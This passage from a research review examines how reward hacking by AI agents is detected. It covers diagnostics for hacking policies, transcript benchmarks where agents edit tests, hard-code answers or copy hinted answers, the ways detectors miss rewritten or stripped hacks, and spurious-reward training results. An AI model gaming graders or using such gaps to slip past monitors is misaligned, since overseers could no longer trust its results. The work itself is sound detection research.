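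| HL5 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 63.9 | 0.15 |
| HF-lite | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 2,041 | 0.16 |
| HF | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 223 | 0.15 |

Roussel first compared the hacking policies with two harmless ones, the drifted policy and the policy from run 6. ESS completely separated the harmless policies from the hacking ones and looked promising as an alarm, but both harmless policies had stayed close to the reference policy. Roussel therefore trained the improved policy to imitate the honest player. Its graded truth was more than double the reference policy's, but its ESS share was only 0.03, so an alarm set at 0.05 would have flagged the best player in the experiment.

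Roussel had expected the degraded policy to set off the alarm too, but it did not, with an ESS share of 0.12. This may be because its choices differed from the reference policy's in many small ways rather than a few large ones, though Roussel thought of this explanation only after seeing the result. ESS therefore fails as an alarm for harm as well as for hacking.

With a threshold of 0.01, the test would still flag all three hacking policies but not the improved policy. Roussel refused to change the threshold after seeing the results. The new threshold would also still flag HL, whose ESS share was 0.00. That would be a false alarm if HL counts as benign, since the repeated runs showed no loss of graded truth.

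The log gave accurate estimates for policies above the original threshold. The degraded policy's estimated proxy score was within 0.010 of its true score, and low enough to reject the policy without running it. Below the threshold, the estimate happened to be right for HF but was 0.122 too low for HF-lite, and no one could have told from the estimates alone which was accurate.

### The search for a match

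Roussel looked for a benign control to match each hacking policy by changing the drifted policy's temperature. The variance of the control's weights had to be between 0.5 and 2.0 times that of the hacking policy's weights, and the control's solve rate had to be at least 85% of the reference policy's.

Roussel had predicted that HF would have a benign match. Temperatures of 2.0 to 2.2 brought the drifted policy into the required range, but its solve rate fell to 0.24–0.28, compared with about 0.63 for the reference policy in the same evaluation. For HF-lite, even a temperature of 2.60 left the variance outside the range. Both searches covered a single family of policies, so a benign match may still exist.

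For HL5, the first candidate, at a temperature of 1.60, solved only 38.8% of its games. Roussel then found a match by lowering the temperature instead, to 0.80, with a variance ratio of 0.84. At that temperature, a word that was five times as likely as another becomes about 7.5 times as likely.

| Policy | Solve rate | Graded truth | Proxy score | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.396 | 4.97 |
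| Matched control | 0.690 | 0.347 | 0.425 | 4.55 |
| HL5 | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 | 5.35 |

The control did better than the reference policy on every measure, so there is little doubt that it was benign. The final comparison therefore had one hacking policy and one control.

### Six diagnostics

Roussel divided the 2,000 logged games into 20 subsets of 100 and calculated six diagnostics for both policies on each subset. The diagnostics were ESS, the variance, the largest weight, the share of total weight held by the top 1% of games, the entropy of the weights (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and the estimated proxy score.

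A diagnostic had to do more than separate the two policies. It also had to follow the reward–truth gap, which is the estimated proxy score minus the estimated true score, more closely than it followed distance. Roussel's rule, set in advance, was

|correlation with the gap| > |correlation with the variance| + 0.15.

In the table, an AUC of 1 means HL5 always had the higher value, and an AUC of 0 means the control always did.

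| Diagnostic | AUC | Correlation with gap | Correlation with variance | Size needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 0.00 | −0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.00 | −0.42 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Weight in top 1% | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.36 | 0.51 |
| Estimated proxy score | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Largest weight | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

None of the six passed. ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44. It needed 0.50, and the difference is small enough to be due to sampling error.

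ESS, entropy and the top 1% each separated the two policies perfectly. Roussel's first analysis missed the ESS and entropy results because it treated high values as suspicious for every diagnostic, but for these two, low values are suspicious. The three results are close to a single finding because all three diagnostics measure how concentrated the weights are. In a subset of 100 games, the top 1% is one game.

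"None of six" overstates the number of real tests, because two of the six, variance and the largest weight, could not have passed. Variance has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the rule required it to have a correlation of 1.15 with the gap. The largest weight followed variance so closely that it needed 1.07. Both are impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### Were the two policies equally far away?

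Policies matched on the variance of their weights can still differ in ESS if their mean weights differ, and that seems to have happened here. Roussel does not report the mean weights, but the published figures put a limit on HL5's. Since no weight is larger than the maximum w_max, the sum of the squared weights is at most w_max times the sum of the weights. It follows that

mean weight ≤ w_max × ESS share.

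An ESS share that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, so HL5's mean weight, which should have been close to 1, was below 63.9 × 0.005, or 0.32. At least two-thirds of the expected weight was missing from the log because HL5 often played in ways that the reference policy almost never did. If HL5 made two minimum-probability guesses in a game, the log would contain that pair about once in a million chances.

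The estimates show the same shortfall. One of Roussel's methods, which does not correct for a low mean weight, estimated HL5's proxy score at 0.194 when the true figure was 0.524. EleutherAI, a research organisation, had a related problem when it used importance sampling to detect exploits that were still rare in training. Its method generated examples from text designed to elicit the exploit, but still underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training.

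Under the same limits, the variance of HL5's weights in the log was at most about 20. The control's variance was similar, so if its mean weight was close to 1, its ESS share was at least 0.04, or 80 games out of 2,000. HL5's ESS was under 10 games. The largest weights were the most likely to be missing from the log, so the log underestimated HL5's variance, and Roussel matched the control to that underestimate.

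HL shows how misleading the variance can be. By the same calculation, its mean weight was below 0.08 and its variance below 1.2, whereas the improved policy's variance was probably about 30. The improved policy had therefore moved much farther from the reference policy than HL when measured by variance, even though HL had moved farther when measured by ESS.

The perfect separation by ESS would therefore be expected if HL5 had simply moved farther than its control, so it isn't evidence that ESS detects hacking. But the experiment also didn't test ESS against a benign policy equally distant by that measure.

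### Other differences between the pair

HL5 and its control had also changed in different ways. The control differed from the drifted policy only in temperature, so its most likely word in every situation stayed the same, while HL5 had learned new ones from the cheating teacher.

Roussel suggests that this explains the pattern in the weights, but did not test the explanation. HL5 may depart from the reference policy in the same direction turn after turn, so a few logged games carry most of the weight. The control may instead spread small differences over many guesses and occasionally produce one large weight.

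The improved policy would have been a better basis for a control. Because it learned by imitation, as HL5 did, using it would have removed the difference in training method. Its variance was probably higher than HL5's, so mixing it with the reference policy at the start of each game could have matched HL5's variance exactly. However, the mixture would still have had a much higher ESS than HL5.

### The problem with the reward–truth gap

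Roussel points out that the gap estimates for HL5 used the same weights that gave it an ESS share of 0.00. A subset dominated by one game has a low ESS, and its estimated gap is close to the result of that game. ESS and the estimated gap can therefore be correlated because both depend on the same unstable weights.

Roussel does not raise a further difficulty, which is that each policy has only one true gap between its proxy score and its true score, measured directly as 0.320 for HL5 and 0.078 for the control. This gap does not vary between subsets of the log, so any variation in a policy's estimated gap is estimation error, and we should not expect a good diagnostic of hacking to track that error.

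The correlations also seem to combine the values from both policies. For a single policy with a mean weight near 1, ESS falls as the variance rises, but here the two are positively correlated. Combining the policies would explain this, because the control had the higher ESS and, in most subsets, the higher variance. The correlations would then mostly reflect the difference between the two policies, and the 20 subsets would add little information.

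If Roussel had used the directly measured gaps in that combined analysis, ESS, entropy and the top 1% would probably have passed the rule, since each separated the pair perfectly. But they could have passed just as well by tracking any other difference between the two policies. A better test of the rule needs many policies with different true gaps, including benign ones whose ESS has also collapsed.

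### Guesses that the reference policy almost never makes

Roussel considers %floor more promising than ESS. The three policies Roussel classes as benign had %floor values of 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the degraded policy and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hacking policies. The improved policy had a very low ESS but a %floor of only 0.01. It mostly played words that were already plausible under the reference policy.

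HL does not fit this pattern. Roussel describes it as neutral on the true goal, and in the repeated runs it solved about 78% of its games, more than the reference policy did. HL is benign under the definition that a benign policy keeps or improves its performance on the true goal, but its %floor of 0.12 is the same as the degraded policy's. Counting HL as benign narrows the gap between benign and hacking policies from 0.05–0.15 to 0.12–0.15.

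HL arguably should set off the alarm, because its proxy score rose above 0.52 without any gain in graded truth, which is reward hacking in the broad sense. On that view, %floor detects the attempt to collect yellow tiles, whether or not the attempt does any damage. But HL and all three hacking policies learned from versions of the same scripted cheat, so %floor may only be detecting that teacher's unusual vocabulary. Training a policy on an honest teacher with equally unusual preferences would show which explanation is right, but Roussel did not do this.

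Roussel noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and %floor was not among the six diagnostics in the matched comparison. The original contrast has three benign policies and three hacking ones. If %floor were unrelated to hacking, the hacking policies would still have the three highest values 1 time in 20, and these three were not independent cases. The measure also depends on how Roussel made the log, because the minimum probability comes from making 15% of guesses at random from a list of 156 words. A language model writing ordinary text chooses among far more actions, and many harmless sentences would contain a choice that the reference policy makes less than one time in a thousand.

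Roussel names two kinds of policy that would break the pattern but does not know whether either can exist in this game. One is a hacking policy that cheats with words that are already plausible under the reference policy. The other is a benign policy that tends to play words the reference policy almost never plays, and HL may already be close to one.

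## Which harmless transcripts should a detector be tested on?

Roussel's diagnostics gave each policy a single value. Evaluators often need to know in which runs the agent cheated, so many detectors score transcripts instead. A transcript is the record of one run, including the task, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their output. The detector may be a language model acting as judge, or a small classifier trained on the text or on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes.

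As with whole policies, a detector's measured accuracy on transcripts depends on which harmless examples, or negatives, it is tested on. The detector may appear accurate because the harmless transcripts differ from the reward-hacking ones in wording, length or topic.

### Runs told to hack that did not

For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected runs of three AI agents on 331 command-line tasks whose automatic checks an agent can pass without doing the intended work. In 6,289 runs, the prompt told the agent to look for a way to do this. A language model classified these runs as 3,632 hacks, 1,216 legitimate solutions and 1,441 runs that earned no reward. In another 2,352 runs, the agents solved the tasks without being told to hack.

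In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used this dataset to compare a GPT-5.4 judge with a classifier they trained on a laptop. The classifier's 14-million-parameter network turns each transcript into 128 numbers, and a logistic regression uses these to estimate the probability of a hack. By their rough estimate, the classifier costs a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as the judge.

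Belenky and colleagues' test set contained 223 hacks, 219 ordinary runs, and 248 runs in which the prompt told the agent to hack but the dataset records no successful hack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the ordinary runs a median suspicion of 0.05 and the runs with no recorded success a median of 0.94. Belenky and colleagues left the latter out of the judge's comparison. They argue that the agents' reasoning in these runs contains visible adversarial content, which the judge is right to flag, so these flags should not count as errors. Bercovich and colleagues had also used only ordinary runs as negatives.

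This argument works if the judge is meant to detect signs of an intention to cheat. If it is meant to find runs that did cheat, any threshold up to 0.94 would produce false alarms on at least half of the 248. A monitor in real use could encounter similar cases, such as an agent that notices a loophole, mentions it and then does the work properly. The exclusion hides how often the judge would flag such an agent.

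However, the 248 runs may not all be harmless. They come from a cleaned dataset of 1,164 legitimate solutions and 1,212 unrewarded runs. Belenky and colleagues describe the unrewarded agents as having refused to hack and then failed, but some may have tried to hack without success. Unrewarded runs make up 51% of the dataset. If the test set has the same proportions, a judge that gave every unrewarded run 0.94 and every legitimate solution 0.05 would also have a median of 0.94. The median alone therefore can't show whether a judge is flagging honest agents or failed attempts to hack.

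In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combine eleven datasets, including *Terminal Wrench*, into a benchmark. They keep the legitimate solutions as challenging negatives and leave out the unrewarded runs as ambiguous. They added *Terminal Wrench* after finishing their experiments, so they report no detector's accuracy on it.

### Should a failed hack count as harmless?

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the labeling of failed hacks matters. They collected 173,561 transcripts of Qwen3-8B solving programming problems under a prompt that told it to pass the tests by any means necessary. In one version of the task, the model could edit the tests. The researchers labeled the transcripts in two ways. One label marks any attempted shortcut, such as weakening a test or hard-coding an answer. The other marks only shortcuts that passed the visible tests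 but failed the hidden ones, so a shortcut that failed the visible tests counts as a negative.

They trained seven detectors with each label. On problems with editable tests, the detectors trained only on successful exploits had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.99 for finding successful exploits, but 0.13 to 0.65 for finding attempts. Six of the seven had AUCs below 0.5 for attempts, so they usually ranked attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Training on all attempts raised the AUCs for attempts to between 0.95 and 1.00.

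The test set had only 333 successful exploits with editable tests, and 80% of them came from three problems, so the figures for successful exploits are less certain. When the tests were read-only, most shortcuts succeeded and the choice of label made much less difference.

### Comparing detectors on the same negatives

Belenky and colleagues mainly compare the judge's score on 219 negatives with the classifier's score on all 467. They also report the classifier's score on the smaller set, which allows a fairer comparison.

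| Detector | Negatives | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 219 ordinary runs | 0.951 | 71.3% |
| Classifier | 219 ordinary runs | 0.965 | 90.6% |
| Classifier | All 467 | 0.947 | 83.0% |
| Judge | All 467 | not given | not given |

The two detectors look equal on AUC in the main comparison, which tested them on different harmless transcripts. When both are tested on the same ones, the classifier has a slightly higher AUC and catches 19 percentage points more of the hacks. The main comparison therefore understated the classifier's performance relative to the judge's.

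The figures also show how well the classifier handled the runs told to hack. The AUC against two groups of negatives is the average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the size of each group. If x is the classifier's AUC against the 248 runs, then

0.9467 = (219 × 0.9650 + 248x) / 467,

which gives x = 0.93. The classifier therefore ranked a hack above one of these runs about 93% of the time. If the judge could only guess between them, its AUC on all 467 negatives would be

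(219 × 0.951 + 248 × 0.5) / 467 = 0.71.

The judge's real figure could be higher or lower. Belenky and colleagues report a median for the group, so they evidently had the scores needed to calculate it.

The classifier had an advantage over the judge, which had only a written prompt, because its training data included other runs of this difficult kind, labeled as negatives.

### Cues unrelated to the exploit

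Bercovich and colleagues' judge had an AUC of 0.97 on the original hacks, whose transcripts still contained the instruction to hack. Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts from the first two actions did about as well, because it could detect the instruction.

*Terminal Wrench* therefore includes two altered versions of each hack. In one, a language model removed the instruction and rewrote the agent's messages to avoid explicit references to hacking. The other has no agent messages, only commands and their output. The judge's AUC fell to 0.95 on the rewritten hacks and 0.92 on the stripped ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of hacks it caught fell more sharply, from 82% of the originals to 62% of the rewritten hacks and 44% of the stripped ones.

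The ordinary runs had the same mean suspicion, 0.1777, in all three comparisons, which suggests that the researchers altered only the hacks. If so, the last comparison was between hacks without commentary and ordinary runs with it, and the missing commentary could itself have affected the judge's scores.

The same problem may affect the classifier. Belenky and colleagues used the rewritten hacks after removing the 34% that still referred to an assignment to cheat. A model had rewritten every remaining hack, but neither paper describes rewriting the negatives, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the rewriter's style.

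The classifier depended on wording. Without the agent's commentary, its AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621, and a new classifier trained without commentary reached only 0.763. After another model reworded 30 hacks that the classifier had caught, it missed seven of them. These results would also make sense if the commentary revealed the cheating. Rewriting the negatives with the same model would show how much of the accuracy comes from the rewriter's style.

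The agents are also unevenly distributed between legitimate solutions and hacks. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of the 1,216 legitimate solutions in *Terminal Wrench*, but only 1,119 of the 3,632 hacks. A detector that flagged every transcript from any other agent would have an AUC of 0.77 while using no information about the task.

Combining datasets can also make a detector look better than it is. Quan and colleagues point out that a detector may score well by separating easy hacks in one dataset from easy negatives in another. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.962 on six pooled datasets, but its average AUC within the individual datasets was 0.943.

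They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a detector. It had an AUC of 0.997 on new examples from the training datasets. When they left the School of Reward Hacks dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell from 0.869 before training to 0.729 afterwards. Some of what the detector learned evidently did not carry over to a dataset it had not been trained on.

Matching harmless transcripts to hacks is one way to remove such cues. Using METR's MALT dataset, Quan and colleagues paired 286 hacks with 286 normal runs, choosing the same task and model where possible. Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each programming problem and averaged the results, so a detector can't raise its score by recognising which problems are easy to exploit.

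### Comparing transcripts in groups

A detector can also use harmless transcripts as a reference while it works. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this with TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding transcripts, of which 249 are benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, including the simulated tool output, and three software engineers reviewed them.

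The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read transcripts singly and 63% when it compared them in groups. Despite its name, this is not the share of hacks caught. It is the macro F1 score, calculated from precision P and recall R. For each class,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the average for hacks and benign transcripts. On TRACE's mix, random guessing would score about 50%, so 45% is poor. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught about 35% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this pattern when it read transcripts singly, with perfect precision but very low recall.

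The group may help by showing the detector what normal work looks like. But the published prompt also tells the detector to compare several transcripts and identify outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one. If the researchers used the same prompt for single transcripts, some of the gain may come from the task matching the instructions.

Deshpande and colleagues also varied the share of benign transcripts in a group from 25% to 90%. All the models got better at naming the type of hack as the share rose. They measured this with a second score, the match rate, which covers only hacks the detector had already found, so it doesn't show whether false alarms became rarer.

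Group comparison may work least well once a policy has learned to cheat in most of its runs, because the benign transcripts then become the outliers. A single hack stands out among nine benign transcripts, but not in a group that is 75% hacks.

TRACE's negatives also probably include few quick but legitimate solutions, because the prompt for writing them asked for thorough implementation, proper testing and no shortcuts. A detector could therefore do well on the benchmark by flagging any agent that seemed to cut corners, even if it would also flag quick, honest work.

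### Changing one flaw at a time

Matched pairs give closer control. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,203 of them for testing reward models, which score answers rather than transcripts. Each pair contains a good answer and a flawed one of similar length, structure and tone.

Two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to include a single type of flaw, such as a fake authority, a missing reasoning step or a missing caveat that the answer needed. Three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, so a reward model could gain little by preferring longer answers. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

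Eight reward models ranked the good answer above the flawed one in 68% to 84% of the test pairs overall, but there were severe failures on some types of flaw. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one model ranked the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

HARVE is a method for correcting these failures without retraining. A reward model of this kind represents an answer as a list of numbers h and calculates its score as w·h, where w is a list of weights. For each of the three or four flaws that a model handled worst, the researchers took the pairs it had judged wrongly and averaged the difference between h for the flawed answer and h for the good one. These averages give directions in which a flaw raises the score. If P is the projection onto those directions, the new weights are

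w′ = w − αPw.

With α = 1, movement in those directions no longer affects the score. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverse the original effect.

Liu and colleagues report that the share of correct choices on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, but the gains in their results table average 24. They also say that all eight models improved on the other flaws, but the table shows losses of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three models.

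The matching did not remove every difference in style. A pair can match in word count and still differ in polish or confidence. The researchers estimated a style direction by comparing long and short good answers. Its average cosine similarity to the flaw directions was 0.40, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction.

Building similar pairs of transcripts would be harder. If an agent reads an answer file in one run and not in the other, its later steps will usually differ too. An evaluator could instead compare the transcripts only through the first step that differs.

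### When a simple check does as well

Activations might reveal cheating that the text does not. A small experiment from July 2026 tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model did not find this loophole until the researcher made the problems harder and added to the prompt both the wrong answer, as a hint, and an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model copied the hint every time, and its true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.

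The best probe separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. But a program that checked whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The probe's AUC was only 0.565 before the model had written anything, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

The researcher then changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping to produce a hack that looked like honest reasoning. The model never learned such a hack, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 instead. The researcher concludes that probes add little when a program can verify the answer. This conclusion rests on one small model, one artificial task and single training runs.

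The simple check's perfect score also depends on which harmless transcripts are in the test. If an expression contains no minus signs, the hinted number is correct, and the check would flag every model that calculated the answer honestly. Including such problems would show whether the probe detects copying or only wrong answers.

Jiang and colleagues' much larger study partly supports the conclusion. A set of linear classifiers on activations had an average AUC of 0.974, while a logistic regression on 22 simple features of the final code and tests reached 0.985. The simple features may have had an advantage, because the language model that labeled the transcripts received some of the same information about how the tests had changed.

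When the model could not edit the tests, activations instead scored higher than the simple features, at 0.996 versus 0.973. A detector that combined both reached 0.997 across all problems. Activations can therefore improve detection even in programming, where tests can check the answer, especially when the exploit leaves fewer obvious traces.

### Hard negatives

The test set should include hard negatives, which are harmless transcripts that share some conspicuous feature with a hack. Ordinary successful runs are not enough, because a detector can classify them correctly just by checking for that feature.

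| Type of transcript | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Clever, legitimate shortcut | The agent replaces a long calculation with a formula that works for every input | Treating short or simple code as cheating |
| Honest failure | The agent tries to solve the problem, but its program fails on an unusual input | Treating wrong answers as cheating |
| Refusal to hack | The agent mentions that it could read the answer file, then solves the task without it | Treating talk of hacking as hacking |
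| Correct answer reached while trying to hack | The agent looks for a loophole, finds none and writes a working program | Treating an abandoned plan as a successful exploit |

The harmless transcripts should include legitimate shortcuts in which an agent honestly changes a test, such as correcting one that contradicts the task. In Jiang and colleagues' test set, 98.2% of the shortcuts on problems with editable tests involved changing the tests, so a detector could do very well on those problems by flagging every test edit.

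A detector should be tested on honest failures because several measures of hacking depend on failing hidden tests. *EvilGenie* found that its hidden tests flagged legitimate attempts. The honest failures need to resemble failed hacks in outcome. Otherwise, a detector trained to find hacking attempts could learn only to recognize failed runs.

Refusals are useful test cases only if the evaluator has checked what the agent did. In *Terminal Wrench*, an agent instructed to hack may produce a legitimate solution because it refused or because it tried to cheat and gave up. The final result looks the same in both cases, but a monitor may need to treat them differently.

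The transcripts in the last row of the table are the hardest to label. Jiang and colleagues found 150 transcripts in which the model used a shortcut and its program still passed the hidden tests. These count as hacks if the detector is meant to catch attempts, but not if it is meant to catch only successful exploits. An evaluator should choose between these definitions before the test and keep such transcripts in a separate group.

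The transcript may not contain enough information to determine the label. *BenchShield* (2026) bases its labels on further evidence, such as the grader's source code and records of whether an exploit affected the reward. A language model that saw only the task, transcript and outcome missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the other runs. Some of those errors may have occurred because the transcript didn't show whether an attempted exploit affected the reward.

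The evaluator should also report a false-positive rate for each kind of negative, because the overall rate depends on the mix of negatives in the test set. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary runs and 50% of hard negatives. Its overall rate is 9.5% if hard negatives are a tenth of the harmless test set, and 27.5% if they are half of it.

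## How much of a gain comes from a correct reward?

Harmless policies and transcripts serve as controls after training. Researchers can also build a control into training by repeating the run with the same starting model, problems and number of steps, changing only the reward. If the score rises just as much with a reward unrelated to correctness, the correct reward did not cause the gain.

### A 21-point gain from coin flips

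Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result of this kind in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. They tried five rewards and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

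| Reward | Answers that earn 1 | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The same, but only on problems where the most common answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | About half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

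For Qwen, random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct ones, a difference of 7.7 points. Most other models did not respond this way. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed accuracy on it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

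Qwen often worked through problems by writing Python code it couldn't run, and the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. But the increase in code can't account for the whole gain. If both accuracies stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points, and using code every time would add only 11.5. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that a Llama model gained from spurious rewards on two tasks where it almost never used code.

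The starting score may also have been too low. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model was so sensitive to its prompt that even an irrelevant one sometimes gave high accuracy. A different prompt might therefore have produced some of the gain without any training.

### Clipping, leaked answers or a strong starting model?

Random rewards should have no effect on average. An answer is as likely to score above its group's average as below it, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out over many updates. To explain a gain, researchers need something that breaks this symmetry, or a reason why random changes help some models more than they hurt them.

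In June 2025, Shao and colleagues did not settle on an explanation for the gain. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change an action's probability. The limit is proportional to the old probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case includes reasoning in code.

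Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculate an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping does make the model more certain of its answers, but not necessarily more accurate. They also found gains in the Llama and QwQ families, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model. A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so random rewards harm it less. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

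A third possibility is that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data and the model was recalling the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test in which models received only the first part of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for a Llama model.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall by tracking perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem, rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo models. Yan and colleagues also report that they could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling certain internal connections in Qwen's middle layers.

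This is good evidence that recall contributes to the MATH-500 gain. For the internal tests, however, the researchers treated every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, and some may have changed for other reasons. Accuracy still rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which they consider free of leaks. The same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

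### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems for *Probe with Participation Trophies*, so leaked answers can't explain the gains they found. They trained checkpoints that OLMo-2-7B's developers had saved at successive stages. An early checkpoint gained almost nothing, even from correct rewards. At the end of pre-training (the long first phase, mostly on web text), correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, a second phase on more selective data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

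However, the effect varied widely across runs and checkpoints. Four of the eight runs from that checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they produced most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A single random-reward run is therefore a poor control, since another seed could give a very different result.

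Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that stronger models gain more because they write better answers. They had two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, each write a set of answers. They then assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy at start | Best run | Mean gain (points) |
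|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. With the pre-training answers, though, the difference depends on one run. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain, while the other fifteen gained an average of about 0.4 points. The comparison with the mid-training answers is stronger, because the mid-training checkpoint still gained about 12 points on average without its best run, compared with about 2 for the other checkpoint. Clipping could also contribute to the difference, because the two checkpoints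 assign different probabilities to the same answers.

The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. They conclude that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour and that random rewards sometimes reinforce it by chance. They acknowledge that the model may only be learning a more reliable way of producing answers.

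Gupta and Joshi treat the dispute as open. Recall probably explains part of the MATH-500 result but not the gains on new problems, and researchers still disagree about clipping. All the accounts agree, and Mao and colleagues formally prove, that a reward drawn independently of the answers carries no information about which of them are correct, so any gain from training with it must come from something else.

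### Dividing the gain into parts

An obvious way to estimate the value of a correct reward is to subtract the accuracy after random-reward training from the accuracy after correct-reward training. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that this difference mixes two effects, and adds a majority-vote reward to separate them. Let U be the accuracy of the untrained model, and let R, M and C be its accuracy after training on random, majority-vote and correct rewards. Then

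C − U = (R − U) + (M − R) + (C − M).

The first part is the null effect, which is the change training produces when the reward carries no information. The second is elicitation, the effect of making the model commit to its own most common answer. The third is reward design, which is what a correct reward adds beyond these two. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The true-minus-random gap, C − R, is the sum of elicitation and reward design.

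Elicitation helps if the model's most common answer is usually right. Gao calls the probability that this answer is right the "prior strength" and varied it in a simulator.

| Prior strength | Null | Elicitation | Reward design | True minus random | Reward design as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.002 | +0.116 | +0.007 | 0.122 | 5% |
| 0.35 | −0.002 | −0.053 | +0.348 | 0.295 | 118% |

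At a prior strength of 0.80, rewarding the majority answer improves the model almost as much as a correct reward would. At 0.35, the most common answer is usually wrong, and rewarding it leaves the model 5.3 points worse than random rewards do. The correct reward then beats the majority vote by 34.8 points and random rewards by 29.5, so the share of the gain over random rewards attributed to correctness is 34.8/29.5, or 118%. The share exceeds 100% because the rest of that gain, the majority vote's lead over random rewards, is negative.

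The share credited to reward design also depends on which intermediate reward is chosen for comparison, so it is not a fixed property of the model. MATH-500 gains were 21.4 points for random rewards, 27.1 for majority-vote rewards and 29.1 for correct rewards. With majority vote as the intermediate reward, the null part is 21.4 points, elicitation is 5.7 and reward design is 2.0, or 26% of the 7.7-point gap between random and correct rewards. Replacing majority vote with the format reward, which gained 13.8 points, would raise that share to 199%.

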